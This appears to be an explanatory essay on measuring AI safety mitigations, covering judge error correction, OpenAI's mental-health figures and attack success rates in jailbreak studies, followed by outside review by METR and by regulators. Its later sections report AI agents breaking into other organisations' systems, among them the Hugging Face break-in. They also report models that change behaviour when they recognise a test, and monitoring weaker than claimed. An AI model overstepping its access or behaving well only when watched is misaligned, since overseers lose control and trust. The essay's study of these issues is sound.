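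Microsoft has also trained parts of the pipeline to write prompts that expose more weaknesses. This makes the tests more useful for finding problems, but a better simulator will find more failures even in an unchanged product. To measure a mitigation's effect, a developer has to use the same simulator and judge before and after adding it.

For products that use speech, Microsoft transcribes the audio and runs the text through its existing tests. This saves a lot of work, but a judge given only the transcript cannot detect that a caller sounds short of breath.

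### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge flags 540 of the 5,000 conversations before the practice adds its symptom filter and 144 afterwards, a fall of 73%. The filter's real effect is larger, because some of the flags are wrong.

The practice's staff check the judge against conversations that they have labelled themselves. They find that it catches 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by STAC researchers, give the formula that connects these errors to the result:

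Flagged rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate)

Solving it for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flagged rate − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 540 (10.8%) | 144 (2.88%) |
| True failures among the flags | 450 | 45 |
| Acceptable replies among the flags | 90 | 99 |
| True failures the judge missed | 50 | 5 |
| All true failures | 500 (10%) | 50 (1%) |

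The filter has therefore cut failures by 90%. With the filter in place, more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. The judge is as accurate as before, but as failures become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of its flags.

The lower the true rate, the more the corrected estimate also depends on knowing the judge's errors precisely. If the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable replies instead of 2%, the estimate without the filter falls only from 10% to 9.5%, but the estimate with the filter falls from 1% to 0.4%. If the judge wrongly flags 1.5%, the estimate with the filter rises to 1.6%. Measuring such small differences in the judge's error rate takes a lot of human labelling. If people check 500 acceptable replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten, its true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 3.6%. It may be easier for people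 to read all 144 flagged conversations, plus a random sample of the others.

The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake before and after the mitigation. This may be false, because a mitigation often changes the length and style of the replies. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and a judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge misses more failures from one system and raises more false alarms about the other, so it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%.

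Something similar happened in an earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues recount. The judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom did so with other models. People therefore need to check the judge separately on replies from each version of a product.

### What zero failures in 5,000 tests means

Now suppose the practice improves its filter until the assistant passes all 5,000 tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing 5,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.06%, this chance is about 5%. The practice can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.06%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper bound.

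A failure rate of 0.06% would mean less than one failure a year at the practice, which receives 1,200 emergencies a year, but 600 a day in a product with a million similar conversations a day.

The bound assumes the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches 90%, the bound rises to about 0.067%, or 670 failures a day. The bound also assumes the tests are independent. If a simulator produced all 5,000 conversations by rewording 50 basic stories, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, for which the bound is about 6%.

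### From a failure rate to a release

With the first filter, the residual risk is 12 mishandled emergencies a year instead of 120, and any of the 12 could be fatal. Whether the practice should release the assistant depends partly on the alternative. The assistant could be an improvement if overworked receptionists would misjudge 30 of the same messages, but not if a nurse would misjudge only two.

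Many organisations enter such an estimate in a risk matrix, where they rank likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the ranks. This is a problem because ranks only show order, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose the practice gives a likelihood rank of 3 to events that happen 10 to 100 times a year, and a rank of 4 to those that happen 100 to 1,000 times. A mishandled emergency has the highest severity, 5. The filter lowers the score from 20 to 15, a fall of 25%, although it prevents 90% of the failures. Reducing failures from 101 to 99 a year would lower the score just as much, and reducing them from 950 to 110 would leave it at 20. MATRA's before-and-after scores for the OpenClaw agent have the same limitation. A matrix is a convenient way to sort a long list of risks, as long as the team keeps the original estimates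 next to the ranks.

The practice might release the assistant in stages, starting with 1,000 messages that a receptionist also reads. Only about five of those messages will be emergencies. Even if the assistant handles all five correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 45%, so the trial cannot confirm a failure rate of 1%. It can reveal cases that the test writers did not think of, such as patients who send a photograph of a rash and no text. Microsoft also released MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, in stages, first to selected customers and then more widely, before a public preview in August 2026.

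After the full release, the practice compares its test results with live use. A random sample of messages would contain very few emergencies, so staff should check a larger share of the messages that mention symptoms. They should also check a smaller share of the rest, in case patients describe emergencies in unexpected words. Staff can also turn each incident into a new test.

Once the practice has revised its tests, it has to run the previous version of the assistant on them too, because it cannot compare a score on the new tests with one on the old. It should also keep some tests hidden from whoever adjusts the filter, since a filter can recognise the exact phrases in a test set and still miss a patient who writes that "an elephant is sitting on me".

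### MAI-Image-1: a before-and-after sequence without rates

Microsoft followed much of this sequence before launching MAI-Image-1, a model that turns written descriptions into images, in autumn 2025. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main areas of risk. They filtered harmful images out of the training data and then evaluated the model in five steps.

| Step | What the team did | What Microsoft reports |
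|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested the model without safety filters, including with jailbreaks | The model produced a limited set of harmful images |
| 2 | Added filters for prompts and images | The filters worked well, but some edge cases remained |
| 3 | Tested the filtered model on Microsoft's own adversarial prompts | A small subset of images needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous; the team added more detectors |
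| 4 | Tested the improved filters on a public benchmark | The filters blocked more images, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous |
| 5 | Reviewed child safety | The model could add children that nobody had asked for, for example to a picture of "people jumping on a trampoline"; the team made the filter more sensitive |

The team worked in a sound order, looking first at the unprotected model and then at the effect of each addition. But Microsoft gives no rates for any step in this account, so readers can tell that the filters helped, but not whether they stopped half of the harmful images or 99% of them.

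Rates alone would not have been enough either, because the team used different tests at different steps. A lower failure rate in step 4 than in step 1 could have come from better filters or easier prompts. To tell which, the team would have had to run the same prompts with and without the filters. The sequence also cannot show how much filtering the training data helped, since the team had done that before its first measurement.

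The more sensitive filter in step 5 also blocked some harmless images, which Microsoft judged acceptable because the subject was child safety. That is a reasonable choice, but a count of the harmless requests blocked would have shown how large this side effect was.

For MAI-Image-2, which followed in spring 2026, Microsoft kept the same basic filters, and people reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand. They found a very small number of potentially harmful but ambiguous images, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft concluded that the risk was low. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful images, a sample of 2,000 independent images would leave an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of harmful images, or 1,500 in every million similar images. In products such as Bing Image Creator, Microsoft also uses another automated judge to check images after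 the model has made them, and teams use patterns in the flagged material to adjust the safeguards.

### OpenAI's figures on suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance

OpenAI has published many more numbers about a harder kind of risk. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an October 2025 update to GPT-5, which the company prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. The update concerned three kinds of conversation: those that suggest psychosis, mania or similar symptoms; those about suicide and self-harm; and those in which someone seems to depend on ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

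For each kind, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and which replies it wants, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. A reply counted as a failure if it did not fully comply with the guide. OpenAI then estimated how common the conversations were and measured the new model in three ways. The automated test scores in the table are the share of replies that complied.

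| | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in failures in live use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Score in the automated test | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by experts | 39% | 52% | 42% |

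The shares are small, but in every million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates could change considerably, because small measurement errors matter a lot when an event is rare. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Counting all the flags would give a prevalence nearly three times the true value.

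The three measures of improvement differ because they use different conversations or baseline models. OpenAI chose the conversations in the automated tests because they were likely to go wrong, so failure rates are far higher there than in ordinary use. On the mental health test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% cut, compared with a 65% cut in live use. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than the previous version of GPT-5. All three measures show an improvement, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

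OpenAI reports how far the failure rate in live use fell, but not the rate itself. Suppose again that 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts. A 65% reduction would leave about 18 bad replies if the old model answered 10% of those messages badly, and 70 if it answered 40% badly. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the residual risk from these figures.

### What happened in later versions

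A mitigation's effect is measured on one version of a model, and the next version may lose some of it. A month after the October update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that 88.3% of GPT-5.1 Instant's replies in difficult mental health conversations complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 94.4% for the October model. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. On emotional reliance, the score fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. GPT-5.1 Instant still scored much higher than the model from before the October update, which had scored 25.1% on mental health and 68.8% on emotional reliance.

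Early measurements from live use instead suggested that performance improved slightly on mental health and declined slightly on emotional reliance. OpenAI had low confidence in both results because the failures are rare and the trial included only a limited number of users.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described changes for cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. ChatGPT can now use short notes about worrying signs in a person's earlier conversations. Safe responses "improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

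The gap between tests and live use appeared again in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from long conversations with simulated users, who react to what the model writes. On self-harm, 90.1% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol were within policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT, so the share outside policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. A test with fixed conversations had shown no significant change, which suggests that the simulated users exposed a weakness the fixed test missed.

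OpenAI released the model because it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm during trials with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have been much more difficult than real ones, in which case the lower score would matter for few people. Or the live trial may have been too small to detect a rare failure. OpenAI gives no figures for the live result, so readers cannot tell which explanation is more likely. OpenAI also runs these tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so some of the unsafe replies might never have reached a user.

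### When people disagree about the right label

Developers check automated judges against people, but people do not always agree with each other. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would still agree half the time.

The usual way to choose an AI judge is to collect several human labels for each reply, treat the most common one as correct, and pick the judge that matches it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include STAC researchers, shows that this method can select the wrong judge. This can happen when a reply has more than one reasonable label but raters must choose only one. People and AI models may choose different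 reasonable labels, and the difference looks like an error by the judge.

Suppose people label 100 replies, of which 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. The first judge labels all 60 clear replies correctly but matches people on only 10 of the ambiguous ones, so it agrees with them 70% of the time. The second judge gets 15 of the clear replies wrong but happens to match people on all 40 ambiguous ones, so it agrees 85% of the time. Based on agreement, the developer would choose the second judge, although it is the only one that mislabels clear replies.

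Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable. An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that an extra option such as "maybe" can serve the same purpose if raters know when to use it. In tests with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial AI models, the standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new one. The new method makes less difference where nearly every reply has one clear label, but it could matter a great deal for emotional reliance, where experienced clinicians often disagree.

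### One attempt or hundreds

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, and developers use it to claim that one model is safer than another or that a mitigation has worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are invalid. The rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack eventually worked, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per request.

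In one published comparison, researchers gave a jailbreak method 392 attempts at each request to a version of Meta's Llama 2, but scored only one reply per request for an established method. The first method succeeded on 89% of requests and the established one on 31%. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 attempts will work 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating requests without any jailbreak. They sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model and collected 50 replies to each, using a setting that makes the replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, their judge labelled at least one reply as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repeating a request seems to work about as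 well as many sophisticated attacks.

The number of attempts to test depends on the threat model. A patient with chest pain will probably describe it to the medical practice once, so the practice should measure how often the assistant fails at the first attempt. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking. If a mitigation reduces the failure rate to 1% per attempt, that person still has about a 40% chance of getting the instructions at least once in 50 independent attempts.

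The requests can also be unsuitable. The 160 requests in the earlier study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly anyone would call harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might break it and answering two would not. A developer using such a test set could block many legitimate questions and report the result as an improvement in safety.

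A red team can be useful without measuring a success rate, since a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons between success rates. They recommend that researchers define exactly what they are measuring, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

### Where the tests stop being a guide

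Even a valid measurement describes only the conversations in the test. Microsoft acknowledges that many widely used benchmarks generalize poorly to real-world settings and cover fewer languages than the models do.

Attackers also adapt to each mitigation, and a fixed test set cannot measure this. A prompt filter may stop every attack in a test set because its developers used those attacks to build it. For a fairer estimate, a company can let testers study the filter and then try to get past it, as a determined attacker would.

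A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, and were more likely to comply with harmful requests that seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. Tests built from such requests would overstate a model's risk, but tests would understate the risk if the model behaves well only under observation. A developer can use a formula to correct for a judge's known error rates, but may not know whether a model's recognition of a test has made the measured risk too high or too low. More realistic tests help, as does comparing the results with live use.

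Finally, a developer also has to measure how a mitigation affects legitimate requests, because an assistant that refused every request would pass any test for harmful replies. OpenAI did this for the safety notes it introduced in May 2026 and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

At the medical practice, false alarms would add to the nurse's work. If the symptom filter wrongly sends her 3% of the 19,900 messages a month that are not emergencies, she has about 600 extra messages to read. At five minutes each, that takes 50 hours. If she falls behind, patients with real emergencies will wait in the same queue, and a test that checks only whether the filter sent her their messages will not measure the delay.

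## Who outside the company can check the results?

Outsiders usually have to start with what a company chooses to publish. Microsoft's 2025 list of methods, for example, comes from a report the company wrote about itself under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. The OECD collects and publishes these voluntary reports.

### What readers can learn from the Hiroshima reports

The OECD's questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks and handles incidents. Organisations can answer at any length, and the 24 that had submitted reports by late November 2025 wrote between 9 and 60 pages, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

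The OECD's work mostly describes what organisations say they do. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early OECD summary of the first 19 reports, says that all the participants reported using several layers of safeguards, and that some relied on outside audits or expert panels. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) then examined 20 submissions for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and called their insights preliminary. Such summaries can show which practices are common, but not whether they work.

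Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. A reader comparing two answers about incident response might therefore be comparing a company-wide policy with a procedure for one product.

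The answers are also hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices in use from plans and pilots, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues blame this partly on the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something without asking how. The medical practice could truthfully answer that it has an incident-response plan even if nobody has rehearsed it.

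Companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and referred readers to their other published documents instead. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. They also recommend including more numbers and clearly distinguishing current measures from planned ones.

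Version 2.0 of the questionnaire, released in 2026, lets a wider range of organisations that develop, provide or use advanced AI submit reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. This could help the medical practice learn how similar organisations manage an assistant they have bought. But having more reports won't make them easier to trust unless someone checks them.

### What the law requires

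The EU, California and New York require parts of this work by law. Their laws include much of what is on Microsoft's list of methods, though they do not follow the list itself.

| Rules | Who must comply | Analysis of possible harm | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers, and some organisations that use the systems | Continuous risk management; fundamental-rights assessment by some users | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
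| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the most capable models | Model evaluation, adversarial testing and risk assessment | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
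| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety framework | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI used for hiring, credit decisions and triage of emergency patients. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and to manage them throughout each system's life. This requirement combines parts of threat modelling and impact assessment.

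Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who the system could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must also notify the authorities of the results.

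These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk start on the same dates, so the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has little practical effect until then.

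The schedule for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which experts drew up in 2025. Its safety chapter comes closest to requiring threat modelling for catastrophic risks, because signatories promise to develop scenarios of how systemic risks could arise. They also promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test the model. The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents,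 depending on the harm.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could cover internal tests such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

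The legal definitions of an incident leave out some failures. Under the EU Act, the chest-pain booking would count as a serious incident if the system were high-risk and the patient died or suffered serious harm to his health. If the receptionist phoned him in time to prevent this, the booking would not count, even though the practice would have the same fault to fix.

SB 53 mainly covers rarer events. Its "critical safety incidents" include loss of control of a model resulting in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI break-in that injures nobody could therefore fall outside the definition unless it involved this kind of deception.

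Many countries have even less in place. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the assessment for the World Internet Conference.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A regulator may lack the expertise to judge the reports it receives, even if they all arrive on time. Anthropic has asked METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, to review several of its risk reports.

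Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials with METR, and answered more than two dozen questions, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR had originally found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so an outside reviewer can change a company's argument as well as assess it.

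Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the narrower October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the internal version of the August report and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions.

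Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations. It gave four arguments for this, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It claimed only that two of these arguments made such misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two made it "somewhat unlikely".

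Several moderately strong arguments can together make a strong one if they do not share a weakness. But if models can recognise tests and behave well during them, both the latest test results and the good record of earlier models become less reassuring.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but for a different main reason, that the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. If the next release is more capable, it could remove their main reason for thinking the risk is low.

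They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. As an invented example, suppose a method rates the risk "low" 95% of the time when it really is low, and 70% of the time when it is higher. Someone who started with even odds would be only 58% sure that the risk was low after seeing that rating. A conclusion can therefore be correct even when the assessment behind it provides little evidence.

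Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have discovered this without METR.

### What METR could see next, and what it could publish

METR obtained much more information for two reports in November. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that, measured on well-specified tasks, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and that much of the acceleration came from AI.

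In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR and Anthropic evidently agreed about the danger at the time but disagreed about whether a safeguard should already have taken effect.

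METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The researchers could say that redactions had occurred and whether their conclusions depended on the missing material. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

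In response to the November assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His reply did not address the October criticism that Anthropic's methods might miss misalignment.

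A separate arrangement gives METR deeper access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture details. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute.

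Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its most open arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks.

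The comparison with bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

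These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since it has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic had no commercial reason to publicize. The larger danger is that a company might withdraw access after an unwelcome report, or that evaluators might soften a report to keep their access.

Preparing material for outside reviewers can also improve a company's own search for incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million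 transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so without having to assemble a complete record for METR.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to bring in auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX; Microsoft is not among them. They signed the accord on 29 September 2026 but set no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the White House has now published:

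| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

Under the accord, the auditor should assess whether the company's controls work, which is more demanding than checking that the right documents exist. The board committee should receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This lets the auditor report problems without going through the managers whose work is under review.

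But the promises are voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Its auditor would then start work up to a month before the company had minimum standards to audit, and those standards could differ between companies.

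The value of an audit will depend on what the auditor is allowed to test. For example, an auditor could check whether anyone follows OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts by triggering an unannounced test alarm on a Sunday night, whereas reading the rule would only confirm that it exists.

### Lawsuits and investigations after an incident

Courts and regulators can demand records that a company would not publish voluntarily. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to a Los Angeles Times report that month, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

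OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the break-in and that staff had noticed earlier signs of trouble. This does not establish that the attack was legally foreseeable or that the safeguards fell below a legal standard, and California still has to prove its case. The outcome may depend on information that OpenAI has not published, such as how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. Each side in a US lawsuit can usually obtain relevant records from the other, so the case could produce better evidence than the company's post-mortem, although a settlement might keep that evidence private.

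The process in Europe is at an earlier stage. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission may also face a dispute over whether its powers cover companies' internal tests. The AI Act exempts some research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes those tests. If they are right, the EU could have strong powers over a model once customers use it but much weaker ones over the tests in which agents broke into other organisations' systems.

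### How much should a company publish?

Publication lets people find mistakes that an organisation and its chosen reviewers missed, as with Canada's benefits assessment. It also lets other developers check whether their own test environments have the same faults. And it informs the people a system may harm, who have no contract with the company and no seat on its board.

Full publication can cause harm too. A detailed threat model may show criminals which route of attack is still open, and the logs of the medical practice's assistant contain patients' health information. Competitors could copy methods that cost millions to develop. McCandlish's worry about helping rivals accelerate is plausible, but withholding details also benefits Anthropic commercially, so outsiders have reason to want an independent reviewer to check each redaction.

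The company can avoid much of this conflict by separating results from the details needed to exploit them. It could publish how often a monitor misses dangerous actions and how many cases it tested, while showing the missed cases only to evaluators. Evaluators need to see both, because the withheld examples in the October review changed METR's view of the monitoring. They also need the right to tell the public when the withheld material makes the company look worse.

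SB 53 takes a similar approach to published documents. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A regulator or court can then compare the original with the published version.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. OpenAI admitted that early signals "should have" led to a faster response to the Hugging Face incident, while the wording in its technical report was "could have". The admission is more useful to engineers, but also to a lawyer who wants to prove negligence. The next company may word its account more cautiously, or ask lawyers to direct the investigation so that the findings become legally privileged. Under Anthropic's current terms, even METR's embedded staff could not read a privileged post-mortem.

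Companies that disclose more than the rules require give critics more to criticise. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming details that it did not have to disclose, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A rival that never looked for such a case, or never wrote about it, may appear safer. If someone checks for omissions, compulsory disclosure reduces this disadvantage because every large developer has to answer the same questions.

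Lawmakers can also protect candid analysis without hiding the facts. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a company can inform the state without immediately informing the public. US law goes further for air accidents by barring people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence. They can still use the facts its investigators gathered.

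A similar rule for AI would let engineers write that an alarm should have stopped a test, while an injured party could still obtain records of the alarm, when it occurred and the response. The rule would work best with an independent investigator, because a company writing its own report could move embarrassing facts into the protected analysis. The rule should also keep penalties for false statements. SB 53 already prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.
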